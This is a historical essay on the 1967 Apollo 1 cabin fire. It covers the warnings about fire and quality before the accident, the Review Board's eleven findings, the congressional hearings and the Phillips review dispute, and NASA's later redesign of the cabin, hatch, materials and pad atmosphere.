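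That evening Rocco Petrone, KSC's director of launch operations, asked John Brooks, the head of NASA's regional inspections office, to find Baron. Brooks interviewed him twice. Baron said his complaints had never reached anyone above his immediate supervisor, and promised to cooperate if someone higher up would listen.

Petrone and a colleague decided these were mainly NAA's internal problems and asked the company to investigate and report back. NAA's managers arranged to see Baron on 23 December. By 4 January they had told Petrone about the interview, but they sent his office no written report. NAA announced on 5 January that it was dismissing Baron. On 24 January he gave Brooks a 57-page report, and Petrone received a copy on 26 January, the day before the fire.

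*The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* argues that NASA and NAA took Baron much more seriously than the newspapers suggested. The dates support that claim for NASA's first response. But NASA then left the inquiry to the company Baron was accusing, which was a poor way to find out whether he was right.

NAA analysed Baron's charges and accepted only that some were partly valid. According to NASA, some NAA officials later testified that about half were well founded. John Hansel, NAA's chief of quality control and the man Baron had most wanted to reach, spoke to a local reporter, John Wasik, on 27 January. He called Baron one of the most conscientious inspectors he had ever had. According to Wasik, Hansel readily agreed that most of the discrepancies were real. Hansel also said that Baron was too much of a perfectionist and could not accept deviations from written test procedures, even when the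 procedures did not fit the work. He later insisted that Baron had no real proof of any major deficiency.

Others shared Hansel's view of inspection. In an oral history interview, Shea (1998) said that inspectors should be "rigorous up to a point". This is partly reasonable, because engineers cannot test a new spacecraft without changing their plans. The test team's 106 deviations during the plugs-out test suggest that Baron was describing a real habit.

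Baron filed so many discrepancy reports that colleagues nicknamed him "D. R.", and he told the House subcommittee that his department had run out of the forms. He was a weak witness, and his testimony on 21 April 1967 relied on hearsay. He said that another NAA employee, Mervin Holmburg, knew exactly what had caused the fire. Holmburg denied it and said that Baron got his information from anonymous telephone calls and passing remarks. About a week after testifying, Baron and his family died when a train hit their car.

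*The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* fairly concludes that Baron's forebodings proved correct, but not for any reason he could document. Its claim that none of the faults he reported was serious enough to cause a disaster is harder to accept. Nobody identified the fault that started the fire, so nobody can rule out a badly installed cable of the kind Baron complained about. But his complaints, as NASA's histories describe them, did not include the danger of fire in an oxygen-filled cabin.

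### Earlier fires in oxygen

Oxygen had already caused serious fires in test chambers. The four below had people inside.

| Date | Place | Atmosphere | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | Isolation chamber, Moscow | Oxygen-enriched, below sea-level pressure | One dead |
| September 1962 | Brooks Air Force Base, Texas | Pure oxygen at about 5 psia | Two men overcome by smoke |
| November 1962 | Navy laboratory, Philadelphia | Pure oxygen at about 5 psia | Four men burned |
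| February 1965 | Navy Experimental Diving Unit, Washington | Oxygen-enriched, above sea-level pressure | Two dead |

B. Dean Smith, a pilot at Brooks, later wrote a memoir about the fire. He and another pilot had been testing Gemini spacesuits in a simulator filled with pure oxygen, and both nearly died, according to WorldCat's entry for *The fire that NASA never had*. AiResearch, which made Apollo's oxygen equipment, the Environmental Control Unit, also had direct experience of the hazard from fires at its plant in Torrance, California, in 1964, 1965 and 1966.

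The two American fires of 1962 happened at about the cabin pressure used in orbit, and everyone survived. Engineers could have read them as a warning about oxygen or as evidence that a crew could survive such a fire. The Navy fire of 1965 was a better guide to the danger on the pad because it happened above sea-level pressure, but spacecraft engineers may not have seen a fire in a diving chamber as relevant.

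Valentin Bondarenko, the man who died in Moscow, was a 24-year-old cosmonaut trainee. Near the end of a long isolation test, he removed his medical sensors, wiped his skin with alcohol-soaked cotton wool and threw it aside. It landed on an electric hotplate and caught fire, and the fire spread to his clothes. Attendants could not open the door until they had equalised the pressure. He died in hospital within a day, less than three weeks before Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space.

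The Soviet Union kept the death secret. Vladimir Golyakhovsky, a surgeon who had emigrated to the United States, described a badly burned cosmonaut in a 1984 memoir published there. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* named Bondarenko and told his story in 1986.

People have since wondered whether the Apollo crew would have lived if NASA had known about Bondarenko's death. In April 1967, when the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of Soyuz 1, NASA administrator James Webb asked whether greater cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union could have saved the lives already lost. Bondarenko's death would have given NASA a vivid example of a man trapped in a burning chamber by a difference in pressure. But it would have taught NASA little new about the basic danger of oxygen, because the Americans had already had several such fires of their own.

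### Warnings on paper, 1964 and 1965

In 1964 Emanuel Roth of the Lovelace Foundation, a medical research organisation, reviewed the literature on cabin atmospheres for NASA. He warned that natural fabrics and most synthetics would burn violently in the Command Module's pure oxygen, and that even materials sold as flameproof would burn. He advised against having combustibles in the spacecraft.

Frank Hendel, a scientist on the Apollo staff at NAA, the company that built the spacecraft, was more specific about where a fire might happen. In a 1964 article in the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets*, more than two years before the accident, he wrote that pure oxygen at 5 psi "presents a fire hazard which is especially great on the launching pad". He added that even a small fire would produce toxic gases, and that nobody had developed a way to fight a fire in pure oxygen. His description was accurate,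 but if anything it understated the danger, because he gave the pressure for orbit rather than the higher pressure used on the pad.

In March 1965, Shea and MSC's crew equipment specialists considered whether to add a second gas to the cabin. Most of the studies they used dealt with fire in space. They decided that pure oxygen was lighter, simpler and safer overall, and that the best protection against fire was to keep flammable materials out of the cabin. The safety of the atmosphere therefore depended on strict control of materials, but Spacecraft 012 later arrived in Florida with nylon netting and Velcro throughout the cabin.

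Another writer correctly predicted that someone would die on the ground, but he was writing about chambers used to simulate space, not launch rehearsals or a fire in a spacecraft. Ronald Newswald, an editor at the magazine *Space/Aeronautics*, reviewed the proceedings of a November 1965 conference on these chambers and wrote that "the odds are that the first casualty in space will occur on the ground". The conference papers dealt mainly with decompression, long stays in the chambers and safety programmes. An article in his magazine, which he probably also wrote, called for recommended practices on chamber atmospheres, medical monitoring and rescue.

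### What Shea heard in 1966

The warnings about fire became more direct in the second half of 1966, and two of them went to Shea personally. The first came from Grissom's crew at the acceptance review on 19 August, a week before Spacecraft 012 reached Florida. Charles Murray and Catherine Bly Cox describe the meeting in their history *Apollo* (1989). The crew were concerned about the amount of flammable material in the cabin, especially the netting and Velcro, which astronauts and technicians liked because they kept loose equipment in place. Shea approved the spacecraft for delivery and told his staff to have NAA remove the flammable material, but he did not follow up himself.

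After the meeting, the crew gave Shea a photograph of themselves with heads bowed and hands together in prayer. The inscription joked that they trusted him but had decided to go over his head. The picture became famous, but the conversation about the netting is much more important because the crew had pointed out a specific hazard to the manager who could have it removed, and he had agreed with them. The fire later spread along the same materials.

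Engineers at MSC were studying fire that month too. The notes to NASA's history list three of their memoranda:

- On 11 August William Gill compared the fire hazard in nearly pure oxygen at 21.0 psia and 14.7 psia.
- On 17 August William Bland wrote about finding room for fire extinguishers on Spacecraft 012 and later crewed flights.
- On 31 August Gill forwarded an evaluation of Freon 1301, a gas for putting out fires, in oxygen at 5 psia.

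The third memorandum concerned the pressure in orbit. Gill's first memorandum is more surprising, because an Apollo cabin would hold oxygen at 14.7 psia or more only on or near the ground. So at least one engineer in Houston was comparing fire hazards at such pressures five months before the accident. Spacecraft 012 still had no extinguisher on 27 January, the day of the fire.

Paige, a senior figure at General Electric, wrote to Shea on 30 September. According to NASA, he warned Shea about the likelihood of spacecraft fires on the ground. General Electric was another Apollo contractor and supported the programme with engineering work and checkout equipment, including at KSC. Shea asked Bland for comments, which Bland supplied on 23 November. Shea replied to Paige on 5 December, enclosing Bland's comments and a description of MSC's programme for controlling nonmetallic materials.

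The enclosures indicate that Shea was still relying on the March 1965 policy of keeping pure oxygen in the cabin and restricting what could burn there. The policy could work only if someone checked that the restrictions were effective in the actual cabin. Shea had particular reason to doubt that they were, because the crew had complained about the netting and Velcro six weeks before Paige wrote.

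Charles Berry, MSC's medical director, gave a last warning about materials on 4 January 1967, when he complained that hazardous materials were harder to eliminate from Apollo than they had been from Mercury or Gemini. He may have been warning about fire, as is often assumed, but as a doctor he could also have been worried about toxic vapours, which NASA had tested for in both earlier spacecraft.

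### Did anyone warn about this test?

Planners did not decide on the closed hatch and the oxygen until 31 October 1966, two years after Roth and Hendel wrote their warnings and ten weeks after the crew raised the question of the netting. The crew then supported the more realistic test. They evidently did not connect their complaint about the materials with the plan to close the hatch and fill the cabin with oxygen.

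Paige's letter was a missed opportunity that is harder to excuse. It reached Shea a month before the planners' decision, and he answered five weeks after the decision. MSC was therefore considering a warning about ground fires while KSC and NAA were preparing the test in which one occurred. However, KSC did not need a safety review from MSC, so the letter had no formal route to the people who rated the test. It could have reached them only if someone had noticed the connection and called KSC.

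Hendel's article, Gill's memorandum and Paige's letter all contradict Frank Borman's claim to Congress that nobody had seriously considered the added danger on the ground. Borman was more careful in the Senate testimony published by NASA. When asked whether there had been negligence, he said he guessed one could call it that, and admitted that "we overlooked the potential hazard of combustibles, pure oxygen and an ignition source". He explained that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of experience with tests in pure oxygen and he had breathed it himself throughout his flight to the hearing. His flight is a weak comparison, because a pilot breathing oxygen through a mask is not sitting in a cabin full of it.

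### Did poor quality cause the fire?

The complaints about quality are relevant to how the fire started, because poor installation or rough handling can damage a wire and lead to an arc. NAA's unfinished work also meant that hundreds of changes had to be made at KSC, and technicians could have rubbed a cable or knocked a coolant pipe on each visit. The link between poor work and the fire is plausible but unproven, because the fire destroyed the most suspect cable. A Senate committee later concluded that the findings of the Phillips review were unrelated to the accident.

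Even if every order had been completed and every wire neatly secured, Spacecraft 012 would still have had the same netting, oxygen and hatch, so poor quality does not explain why the fire was fatal. Fixing every quality problem that Phillips and Baron raised would have left this danger in place.

### How much was hindsight?

Fire was not among the problems that most worried NASA's managers in January 1967. On the day of the accident, officials and company heads were meeting in Washington, where Phillips was due to present a list of Apollo's ten biggest problems. The full list, given in NASA's notes, included funding, late deliveries, cracked tanks, a lunar module engine, software, quality assurance and personal errors, but not cabin fire.

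The managers had some reason for confidence. By then 19 Americans had flown in space, seven of them twice, without serious injury in spacecraft that used pure oxygen. Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, admitted in testimony quoted in Time's *Locking the Fire Doors* that this record had made the agency less alert to fire. Neither the flights nor the uneventful altitude-chamber runs had tested whether a crew would survive one.

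Some of the warnings look impressive mainly because we know what happened next. The lemon, the prayer photograph, Schirra's unease and Baron's premonition would probably be forgotten if the test had gone well. Engineers and pilots often complain about new machines, and people rarely remember the gloomy remarks made before successful flights. KSC could not have stopped work for every report Baron filed. R. E. Reyes, a KSC engineer, said NASA would not have reached the Moon until 2069 if it had.

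Unlike the other warnings, those about fire concerned a physical hazard that NASA could have tested. Kurt Debus, the director of KSC, told a House committee in April 1967 that his staff had considered the possibility of fire ever since Alan Shepard's flight in 1961, but had "no concept of the possible viciousness of this fire and its speed". He said he shared responsibility for the accident and found it very difficult to understand why they had not thought deeply enough to identify the test as very hazardous.

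His explanation is believable, but NASA could have learned how fast a fire would spread by burning the cabin's materials together in a mock-up before the test, as it did after the fire.

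## What did the Review Board and Congress conclude?

The Review Board concluded that the conditions of the plugs-out test were extremely hazardous and that the organisations responsible for it had failed to recognise this. It blamed no individuals, and it did not study how Apollo's managers worked together in practice. A Senate committee accepted the Board's account, but three senators criticised NASA for keeping the Phillips review from Congress.

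### The Board and its panels

Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, set up the Board orally on the day of the fire and confirmed it in writing the next day. He acted under a NASA instruction of April 1966, reprinted in the Board's report, which allowed him to order an independent investigation of a major failure. "Independent" meant only that the investigation would be separate from the office running the programme, and its members were still to be "appropriate NASA officials".

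| Member | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Floyd Thompson (chairman) | NASA, Langley Research Center | Director |
| E. Barton Geer | NASA, Langley Research Center | Associate chief, flight vehicles and systems |
| Frank Borman | NASA, MSC | Astronaut |
| Maxime Faget | NASA, MSC | Director of engineering and development |
| John Williams | NASA, KSC | Director of spacecraft operations |
| George White | NASA headquarters | Director of reliability and quality for Apollo |
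| Charles Strang | US Air Force | Chief of missile and space safety |
| Robert Van Dolah | US Bureau of Mines | Research director, explosives research |

Seamans's first list also included two men from outside government. Frank Long, a vice president of Cornell University, left on 1 February because he could not serve full time, and Van Dolah replaced him. George Jeffs, NAA's chief engineer for Apollo, left on 2 February. According to *Moonport*, Jeffs told a House subcommittee that nobody had given him a reason. Seamans's memorandum of 28 January lists Jeffs, so he was a member for five days, although *Moonport* says he was on the Board for one day and suggests that he may only have thought he was a member. Both men stayed on as consultants.

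Jeffs had an obvious conflict of interest, because his company had built the spacecraft. Williams had a similar conflict, because his staff at KSC had prepared the spacecraft and approved the test procedure for publication, but he kept his seat on the board.

The Board gave most of the detailed work to 21 panels. NASA employees chaired 20 of them, and an Air Force officer chaired the other, which assembled the final report. A Board member or the Board's lawyer supervised each panel. Williams supervised Panel 7, which reviewed the test procedures. Its chairman, like Williams, came from KSC. W. Bland of MSC, who chaired the materials panel, was evidently the William Bland whose comments Joseph Shea had enclosed in his reply to Hilliard Paige's warning about fires on the ground.

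By 22 February about 1,500 people were working directly on the investigation, 900 of them from industry and universities. The Board met in closed session every afternoon and worked from a numbered list to approve each test and each removal of equipment. Thompson told the members supervising the panels to make sure minority views received proper consideration. If a panel could not settle a serious disagreement, its report had to describe it.

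On 31 January, four days after the Apollo fire and while the Board was still organising its work, another oxygen fire killed two airmen in a test chamber at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas. Strang followed the investigation of that fire for the Board.

The Board finished its report at noon on 8 April, ten weeks after its first meeting, although the covering letter is dated 5 April. All eight members agreed to every finding, determination and recommendation.

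### The eleven findings

Each of the Board's conclusions begins with a finding, which states a fact. A determination then gives the Board's judgement of what the fact means, and in most cases a recommendation follows.

| No. | Finding | Determination | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power failed for a moment; several arcs occurred, but no single ignition source is certain | An arc near the Environmental Control Unit was the most probable cause | None |
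| 2 | Combustibles lay near possible ignition sources, in oxygen at 16.7 psia | Test conditions were extremely hazardous | Severely restrict combustibles |
| 3 | The fire burst the cabin and made its atmosphere toxic | The crew lost consciousness rapidly and died soon afterwards | None |
| 4 | Pressure held the inner hatch shut until the cabin burst | The crew were never able to escape | Make exit quicker and simpler |
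| 5 | The responsible organisations did not identify the test as hazardous or prepare for a cabin fire | Safety precautions were inadequate | Monitor the safety of all tests; improve equipment, training and escape routes |
| 6 | Communications failed frequently | The system was unsatisfactory | Improve it before the next crewed flight |
| 7 | Revisions to the procedure came late, and it differed from the crew's checklists | Neither problem contributed to the accident, but testers lacked time to learn the procedure | Do not start a test until its procedure has been distributed in good time |
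| 8 | A fire in a full-scale mock-up closely matched the accident | Such tests give a realistic measure of risk | Test mock-ups in flight configuration |
| 9 | The cabin was designed for pure oxygen | This is a severe fire hazard unless combustibles are controlled | Test the redesigned cabin in a mock-up; keep studying a second gas |
| 10 | Design, workmanship and quality control were deficient | The deficiencies were an unnecessary hazard and would endanger later flights | Correct wiring, joints and coolant leaks; test for vibration; study fire extinguishing |
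| 11 | Records, specifications and test requirements were incomplete or out of date | Management problems had sometimes slowed the response to changing requirements | Clarify each organisation's responsibilities |

Findings 5 and 11 deal most directly with management. Finding 5 is severe, but it doesn't name the organizations it criticizes, referring only to "those organizations responsible for the planning, conduct and safety of this test". The panel reports show that these were NAA, KSC's spacecraft operations staff and the safety offices.

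Finding 11 gives examples of poor control. Besides the unfinished work and the unsigned constraints list, the configuration records lacked 22 recent engineering orders on the day of the fire. Some of the equipment on board had not completed its certification, and nobody had updated the test specification since August 1966. Yet the board recommended only that NASA make "every effort" to clarify responsibilities. It assigned no one to do this and set no standard for judging success, whereas Finding 7 led to a rule that a test conductor could apply on the morning of a test.

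NAA challenged several findings in written comments, which NASA published with the Board's later papers. It said only four of 829 equipment items had lacked full certification and that all four were suitable for a test on the pad. It described the missing signatures on the constraints list as a formality and saw little value in vibration tests of a complete Block II spacecraft. It repeatedly argued that there was no evidence that a particular defect had contributed to the fire.

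This was often true, but it did not answer the Board's criticism. In February Strang had told the panel chairmen to report the immediate causes of the accident and also any deficiency that could harm the Apollo programme. On 16 May four Board members, all from NASA, reviewed NAA's comments and decided that no finding needed changing.

### What Thompson said about management

Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked Thompson at a hearing on 11 April where in NASA's management the main deficiency lay. He replied by letter three days later that the overall structure of the programme was sound, both in government and at the contractor. He was concerned about purchasing, inspection, checkout and acceptance at lower levels. If any level was to blame for the deficiencies, he wrote, it was "the design and layout engineering level".

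He also explained that the Board had described the formal responsibilities of each level but had not examined how the levels worked together in practice. It "did not consider itself to be charged with the responsibility of management analysis", which would have taken several more months.

But Seamans had instructed the Board in writing to consider "design, procedures, organization, and management", so Thompson was conceding in his letter that the Board had left out part of its assignment. He also had little basis for calling the structure sound, because he had only examined it on paper. And blaming the layout engineers makes much more sense for the exposed wiring and weak pipe joints than for the decision by planners in Florida to seal three men in a cabin full of oxygen.

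The Board had documents that could have started such an analysis. At Congressman William Ryan's request, Thompson sent the House subcommittee letters from 1966 about late test procedures. In one, George Sasseen, who managed spacecraft operations at KSC, told the safety staff that the contractor's delivery dates for Spacecraft 011 could not be improved. If they still insisted on their full review time, he wrote, they should negotiate the delay with the schedulers. The safety staff were formally entitled to 30 days, but if they used that time, they would have to take responsibility for slowing the programme.

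### Six conditions and one explanation

The Board could not identify the source of ignition, but it listed six conditions that had led to the disaster:

1. A sealed cabin with a pressurised oxygen atmosphere
2. Combustible materials throughout the cabin
3. Vulnerable wiring that carried the spacecraft's power
4. Vulnerable pipes that carried a combustible and corrosive coolant
5. Inadequate means of escape for the crew
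6. Inadequate arrangements for rescue or medical help

The oxygen, the combustibles and the lack of a quick way out explain the deaths, whichever wire started the fire. Other items on the list are less certain causes. The coolant may have played no part, and better rescue arrangements would probably not have saved the crew.

The Board concluded that these conditions had come about because the Apollo team, absorbed in the difficult problems of space travel, had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Time's *Blind Spot* quotes NAA's president, Leland Atwood, as testifying in April that pad testing had "seemed to be almost mundane and routine", and a senior NASA engineer as calling it "our blind spot".

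This seems to describe accurately how people at NASA and NAA thought. It doesn't explain why the neglect continued after some of them were warned in 1964 and 1966, and none of the eleven findings mentions those warnings.

### Recommendations the Board did not make

*Moonport* says the Board recommended a hatch that could be opened in two to three seconds. But the Board's Finding 4 recommends a quicker and simpler exit without specifying a time, and none of the other ten findings specifies one either.

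*Moonport* also says the Board recommended that NASA land on the Moon before the end of 1969, put safety ahead of that date, and keep Congress informed of serious problems. None of this is in the Board's recommendations, but all three points are in those the Senate committee published in January 1968, so *Moonport* probably confuses the two reports.

NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), a page on the agency's website, could cause the same confusion because it is an excerpt from the Senate report. The senators wrote its well-known judgement that past successes had led to "overconfidence and complacency".

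### The hearings

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, announced a full review the day after the fire. He told his staff not to impede NASA's own inquiry. His committee heard witnesses on seven days between 7 February and 9 May 1967. The early sessions were closed, according to NASA's history of the spacecraft, but the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says the committee later published many of them. In the House, Olin Teague's Subcommittee on NASA Oversight waited for the Board's report.

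The Review Board delivered its report to James Webb, NASA's administrator, on Sunday 9 April and testified to Teague's subcommittee on Monday morning, afternoon and evening. Nine of the panel reports, including the one on test procedures, did not reach Webb until that Monday. The legislators therefore had to question the Board with almost no time to study the evidence behind its findings.

Donald Rumsfeld, then a congressman from Illinois, asked who had been responsible for each part of the emergency arrangements on the ground, which the Board's report did not make clear. Thompson sent an answer on 27 April. John Wydler of New York asked about secrecy. Kurt Debus, the director of KSC, had forbidden staff to discuss the technical side of the accident with anyone except the Board. According to *Moonport*, Debus lifted the restriction on 11 April, after the Board had reported, and his explanation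 seemed to satisfy Wydler.

Senator Smith asked for a summary of the complaints by Thomas Baron, the NAA inspector. Baron had testified to the Board on 7 February and given it a second, 275-page report. Thompson's summary lists Baron's safety complaints as smoking near hazardous work, missing safety nets, falling objects and lifts that did not work.

### The dispute over the Phillips review

The angriest exchanges were about whether NASA had concealed the review of NAA that Samuel Phillips led in late 1965. ABC News reporter Jules Bergman had seen a copy and told Senator Walter Mondale about it. On 27 February, Mondale asked NASA's witnesses about a Phillips report. Mondale recounts their replies, including "I know of no unusual General Phillips report," in the additional views printed with the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

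On 11 April, a House member asked Atwood about the Phillips report. Atwood replied, "The Phillips report to whom?" and said that Phillips had not given his company a copy of any report. On 4 May, he told the Senate committee that the review had been very comprehensive and that he had put great emphasis on it. On 9 May, NASA's witnesses called the review "an extraordinary effort". By then everyone knew the document existed, but the committee had first obtained it from an unofficial source.

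NASA and NAA officials maintained that Phillips had left only informal notes. Mondale called this a "semantic waltz". He pointed out that the document was titled *NASA Review Team Report* and referred to itself as a report at least ten times.

The committee said that NASA should have informed it of a serious problem, though it accepted that NASA need not publish all the details of its dealings with contractors. NASA had a reasonable argument for confidentiality, because a contractor may be less frank if every criticism of it becomes public, but this did not justify keeping the problem from the committee or giving evasive answers. Webb's surprise in February may have been real, since the findings had apparently gone no higher than Seamans. Atwood did not have that excuse, because Phillips had sent him the findings.

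NASA's witnesses also testified that the Phillips findings were unrelated to the accident. *Moonport* says that the committee finally had to agree, but the Senate report presents the statement only as NASA's testimony. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy noted in their additional views that nobody had found the exact source of ignition and that Spacecraft 012 was on the production line when Phillips's team inspected the factory. They were right that the review was relevant to the inquiry, though they did not claim that poor work had caused the fire.

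Brooke and Percy proposed requiring NASA to report to Congress whenever a major contract was heading for a 15 per cent cost overrun, a contractor missed more than five major deadlines in a year, or problems required an exceptional review like the one Phillips led. Mondale was harsher. He accused NASA of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information", and saw no sign that it intended to change.

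### The Senate report

The committee published its report on 30 January 1968, a year after the fire. It concluded that no single person bore all the responsibility, because many people had failed to recognise a hazardous situation. It also found that technical work and management had fallen below the standard Apollo required. Its clearest example of poor workmanship and inspection was a wrench socket that investigators had found in the burnt cabin.

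The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences pressed NASA harder than the Board had on why nobody recognised the danger. NASA's only explanation was that its officials believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. A fire needs oxygen, fuel and something to light it, so they thought removing the third was enough. According to the committee, this belief also influenced the decisions to do without a quick-opening hatch and a fire extinguisher, both of which carried risks in space.

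This explains more than complacency does, because it shows how a sensible aim weakened the other protections. Engineers who are confident that a fire cannot start have little reason to accept the risks of equipment for surviving one. But this explanation fits badly with MSC's March 1965 decision, which relied on keeping flammable materials out of the cabin. NASA could guard against fire both by controlling materials and by preventing ignition, yet it made exceptions for some flammable materials while assuming that nothing would ignite them.

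The senators disagreed about the schedule. The committee wanted NASA to put safety first even if that meant missing the 1969 target, but said it would regret a delay and called the date an essential management tool. Brooke and Percy wrote that a landing in the next decade would "in no way be a political or technical disaster".

### Did NASA investigate itself?

Many reporters predicted that the full story would never come out, because most of the Board's members worked for NASA. Percy and Rumsfeld also objected that no member came from outside government. The Board also reported to Webb and could not release its final report without his approval. Shea and Rocco Petrone, KSC's director of launch operations, sat on its advisory group, while Debus and Phillips were official observers. All four had helped to manage the programme under investigation.

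Webb's defence was that Apollo was so complex that only people who already knew the spacecraft and NASA's procedures could investigate it properly. That was a good reason to put NASA engineers on the panels that took the spacecraft apart, but a weaker reason to give them six of the Board's eight seats. Van Dolah, a combustion expert from the Bureau of Mines, showed that an outsider could contribute.

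The Senate committee concluded that the Board was objective, citing the Board's criticism of NASA. The record largely supports this conclusion. Williams signed a finding that condemned the planning of a test his own staff had helped to run. Panel 7, which he supervised, was just as critical. The Board also published the contractor's objections, along with letters that embarrassed KSC.

The Board was less forthcoming about senior managers. Its eleven findings do not identify who accepted the oxygen atmosphere for the test or who had received warnings about fire, and it did not examine how managers actually worked together. One would expect NASA employees to be most reluctant to judge their superiors on these subjects, but lack of time is another possible explanation. The Senate committee, which had a year and no NASA members, did not name those responsible either. Congress did, however, bring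 the Phillips review to light. NASA's witnesses said they had given the review's results to the Board, but the Board's findings do not mention the review.

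## What did NASA change, and did it work?

NASA rebuilt the Apollo cabin so that a fire would have much less to burn and the crew could get out in seconds. It also stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. No later Apollo crew had a comparable cabin fire. NASA was less successful at recognising dangerous work on the ground. In March 1981, nitrogen fatally injured three technicians at a Shuttle launch pad after someone had marked a change to the test procedure as adding no hazard.

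On 1 February 1967, five days after the fire, MSC told its contractors and other agencies to stop all MSC tests that put people in high concentrations of oxygen, according to Apollo Explorer. The permanent changes took more than a year. The following were the main ones NASA made in response to the Review Board's findings.

| Board's finding | Change |
|---|---|
| 2: Combustibles near ignition sources | Metal, Teflon and glass fibre replaced most of the nylon and other plastics |
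| 4: Crew could not open the hatch | One hatch, opening outward |
| 5: Nobody identified the test as hazardous or prepared for a fire | Automatic hazardous rating for tests in pure oxygen; independent safety offices; rescue training and equipment |
| 7: Late changes to the procedure | Safety review of every change at KSC |
| 8 and 9: Need for full-scale fire tests; danger of pure oxygen | Burn tests of the new cabin; oxygen and nitrogen on the pad |
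| 10: Weak wiring, joints and coolant pipes | Protective covers, stronger joints, a fire extinguisher |
| 11: Unclear responsibilities | KSC control of contractors' work in Florida; a strict board for design changes in Houston |

### The redesigned cabin

The new hatch was a single door that the crew could open even with excess pressure in the cabin. A cylinder of compressed nitrogen helped move it, and opening it also released the hatch in the launch cover. *Moonport* says an astronaut could unlatch it in three seconds, and NASA's history of the spacecraft gives five seconds for opening it. NASA's *Safety*, a description of the Block II spacecraft, allows the crew up to seven seconds and a ground crew about ten. All these times are a small fraction of what the three old hatches required.

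A mechanism and seal similar to those on Gemini kept the new hatch from opening by accident in space, so the solution had been available before the fire.

Engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on over 500 materials to find replacements for the cabin's combustibles. Aluminium covers replaced the nylon debris nets, and a combination of Teflon, polyester and glass fibre replaced the nylon Velcro. Flammable items that had to stay on board went into fireproof containers. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences considered this control of materials the most significant improvement. That seems right, because controlling materials limited the damage from a fire whatever its cause.

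NASA gave the spacesuits an outer layer of Beta cloth, a glass-fibre fabric, over 14 layers of fire-resistant material. According to TIME's *Fireproofing Apollo*, this would protect an astronaut in a fire for several minutes. Beta cloth wore out easily, so the makers patched the elbows, shoulders and back with a tougher metallic cloth.

The Board never identified the faulty wire, so NASA had to protect all the wiring, about 15 miles of it. Technicians enclosed the cables in the cabin in aluminium and separated power wires from other wires with Teflon. They replaced the soldered aluminium oxygen pipes with stainless steel and armoured the exposed coolant joints that they could not eliminate. NASA kept the water-glycol coolant. It also gave the crew three oxygen masks with their own supply and an extinguisher that sprayed jellied water. Ports in the panels let the crew spray a fire behind them.

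Some flammable material remained. In late 1967, NASA and its contractor found that 23 metres of coaxial cable might burn in Spacecraft 101, which was due to carry the first crew. They decided to wrap one bundle and leave the rest, because replacing the cable could damage other wiring. Aleck Bond, speaking for MSC's new Materials Selection Review Board, questioned the decision. George Low, who had succeeded Joseph Shea as manager of the Apollo spacecraft, replied that it had come from the highest level and that Bond's board could only make recommendations. But Low also required his own change board to assess every such exception and pass it to Samuel Phillips in Washington.

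This exemption resembles those that had let nylon into Spacecraft 012, because engineers again had a reasonable argument for one item. But senior managers now saw the exceptions together, and engineers were burning complete mock-ups to find out whether a fire would spread.

The changes that reduced the risk of fire also added weight. TIME reported that they made the spacecraft 3,500 pounds heavier, including the extra fuel it would need, which left a margin of only 350 pounds on the Saturn V. The Command Module needed larger parachutes to land safely, so NASA had to prove a modified landing system. Two parachute drop tests failed in early 1968.

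### Why pure oxygen was still unsafe on the pad

Low hoped that better materials would be enough. In 1967 he told TIME that NASA would have a spacecraft "in which we probably won't be able to even start a fire". NASA at first planned to keep using pure oxygen on the pad, but it modified the spacecraft to allow air there if full-scale tests showed a need.

A Senior Flammability Board, set up in September 1967 under MSC's director, Robert Gilruth, organised the tests. The manufacturers built mock-ups that closely reproduced the cabins' shape, wiring and equipment. According to NASA's *Apollo Flammability Tests*, engineers lit 41 fires in a mock-up of the lunar module in October and November. They then lit 102 in Boilerplate 1224, a mock-up of the redesigned Command Module, between December 1967 and February 1968. They tested the Command Module in three atmospheres:

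| Atmosphere | Oxygen pressure (psi) | Nitrogen pressure (psi) | Condition represented | NASA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure oxygen at 6.2 psi | 6.2 | 0 | Orbit | Keep |
| 60% oxygen, 40% nitrogen at 16.2 psi | 9.7 | 6.5 | Proposed pad atmosphere | Adopt |
| Pure oxygen at 16.2 psi | 16.2 | 0 | Pad atmosphere of January 1967 | Abandon |

After NASA had removed as much flammable material as it thought practical, engineers lit 28 fires in one series of tests in pure oxygen at about 16 psi, and 13 burned fiercely, according to TIME's *Change in the Atmosphere*. Because the engineers chose where to light the fires, the results do not show how likely an accidental spark was to start a spreading fire. But they do show that Low's hope had failed and that the cabin still held enough fuel for a serious fire in dense oxygen.

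NASA's own account is more favourable than TIME's. It reports that Gilruth concluded the fire hazard had fallen drastically. It also says that many fires went out by themselves and that a crew could easily have dealt with all of them with the extinguishing equipment. Both accounts may be accurate about the cabin's improvement, since 15 of the 28 fires TIME reported evidently did not blaze. But a crew strapped into their couches would still have had to reach the fire in time, and NASA's decision to give up pure oxygen on the pad suggests that it did not want to depend on them doing so.

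### How the 60/40 mixture worked

The designers needed enough nitrogen to slow a fire on the pad and enough oxygen to keep the crew alive if they had to breathe cabin air after launch. After the cabin vented to about 5 psi during the ascent, a 60 per cent oxygen mixture would leave 3 psi of oxygen, almost the same as in sea-level air. The mixture also required no structural changes.

On the pad, the mixture still had about three times the oxygen pressure of ordinary air, and the cabin was more flammable than a normal room. But materials burned very similarly in the mixture at 16 psi and in pure oxygen at 6 psi, according to Apollo Explorer's chronology. The new pad atmosphere was therefore no worse for fire than the one NASA had already accepted for orbit.

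The engineers had also considered helium instead of nitrogen. They rejected it because its advantage against fire was extremely small, it posed the same medical problems, and they did not know how the spacecraft's equipment would behave in it.

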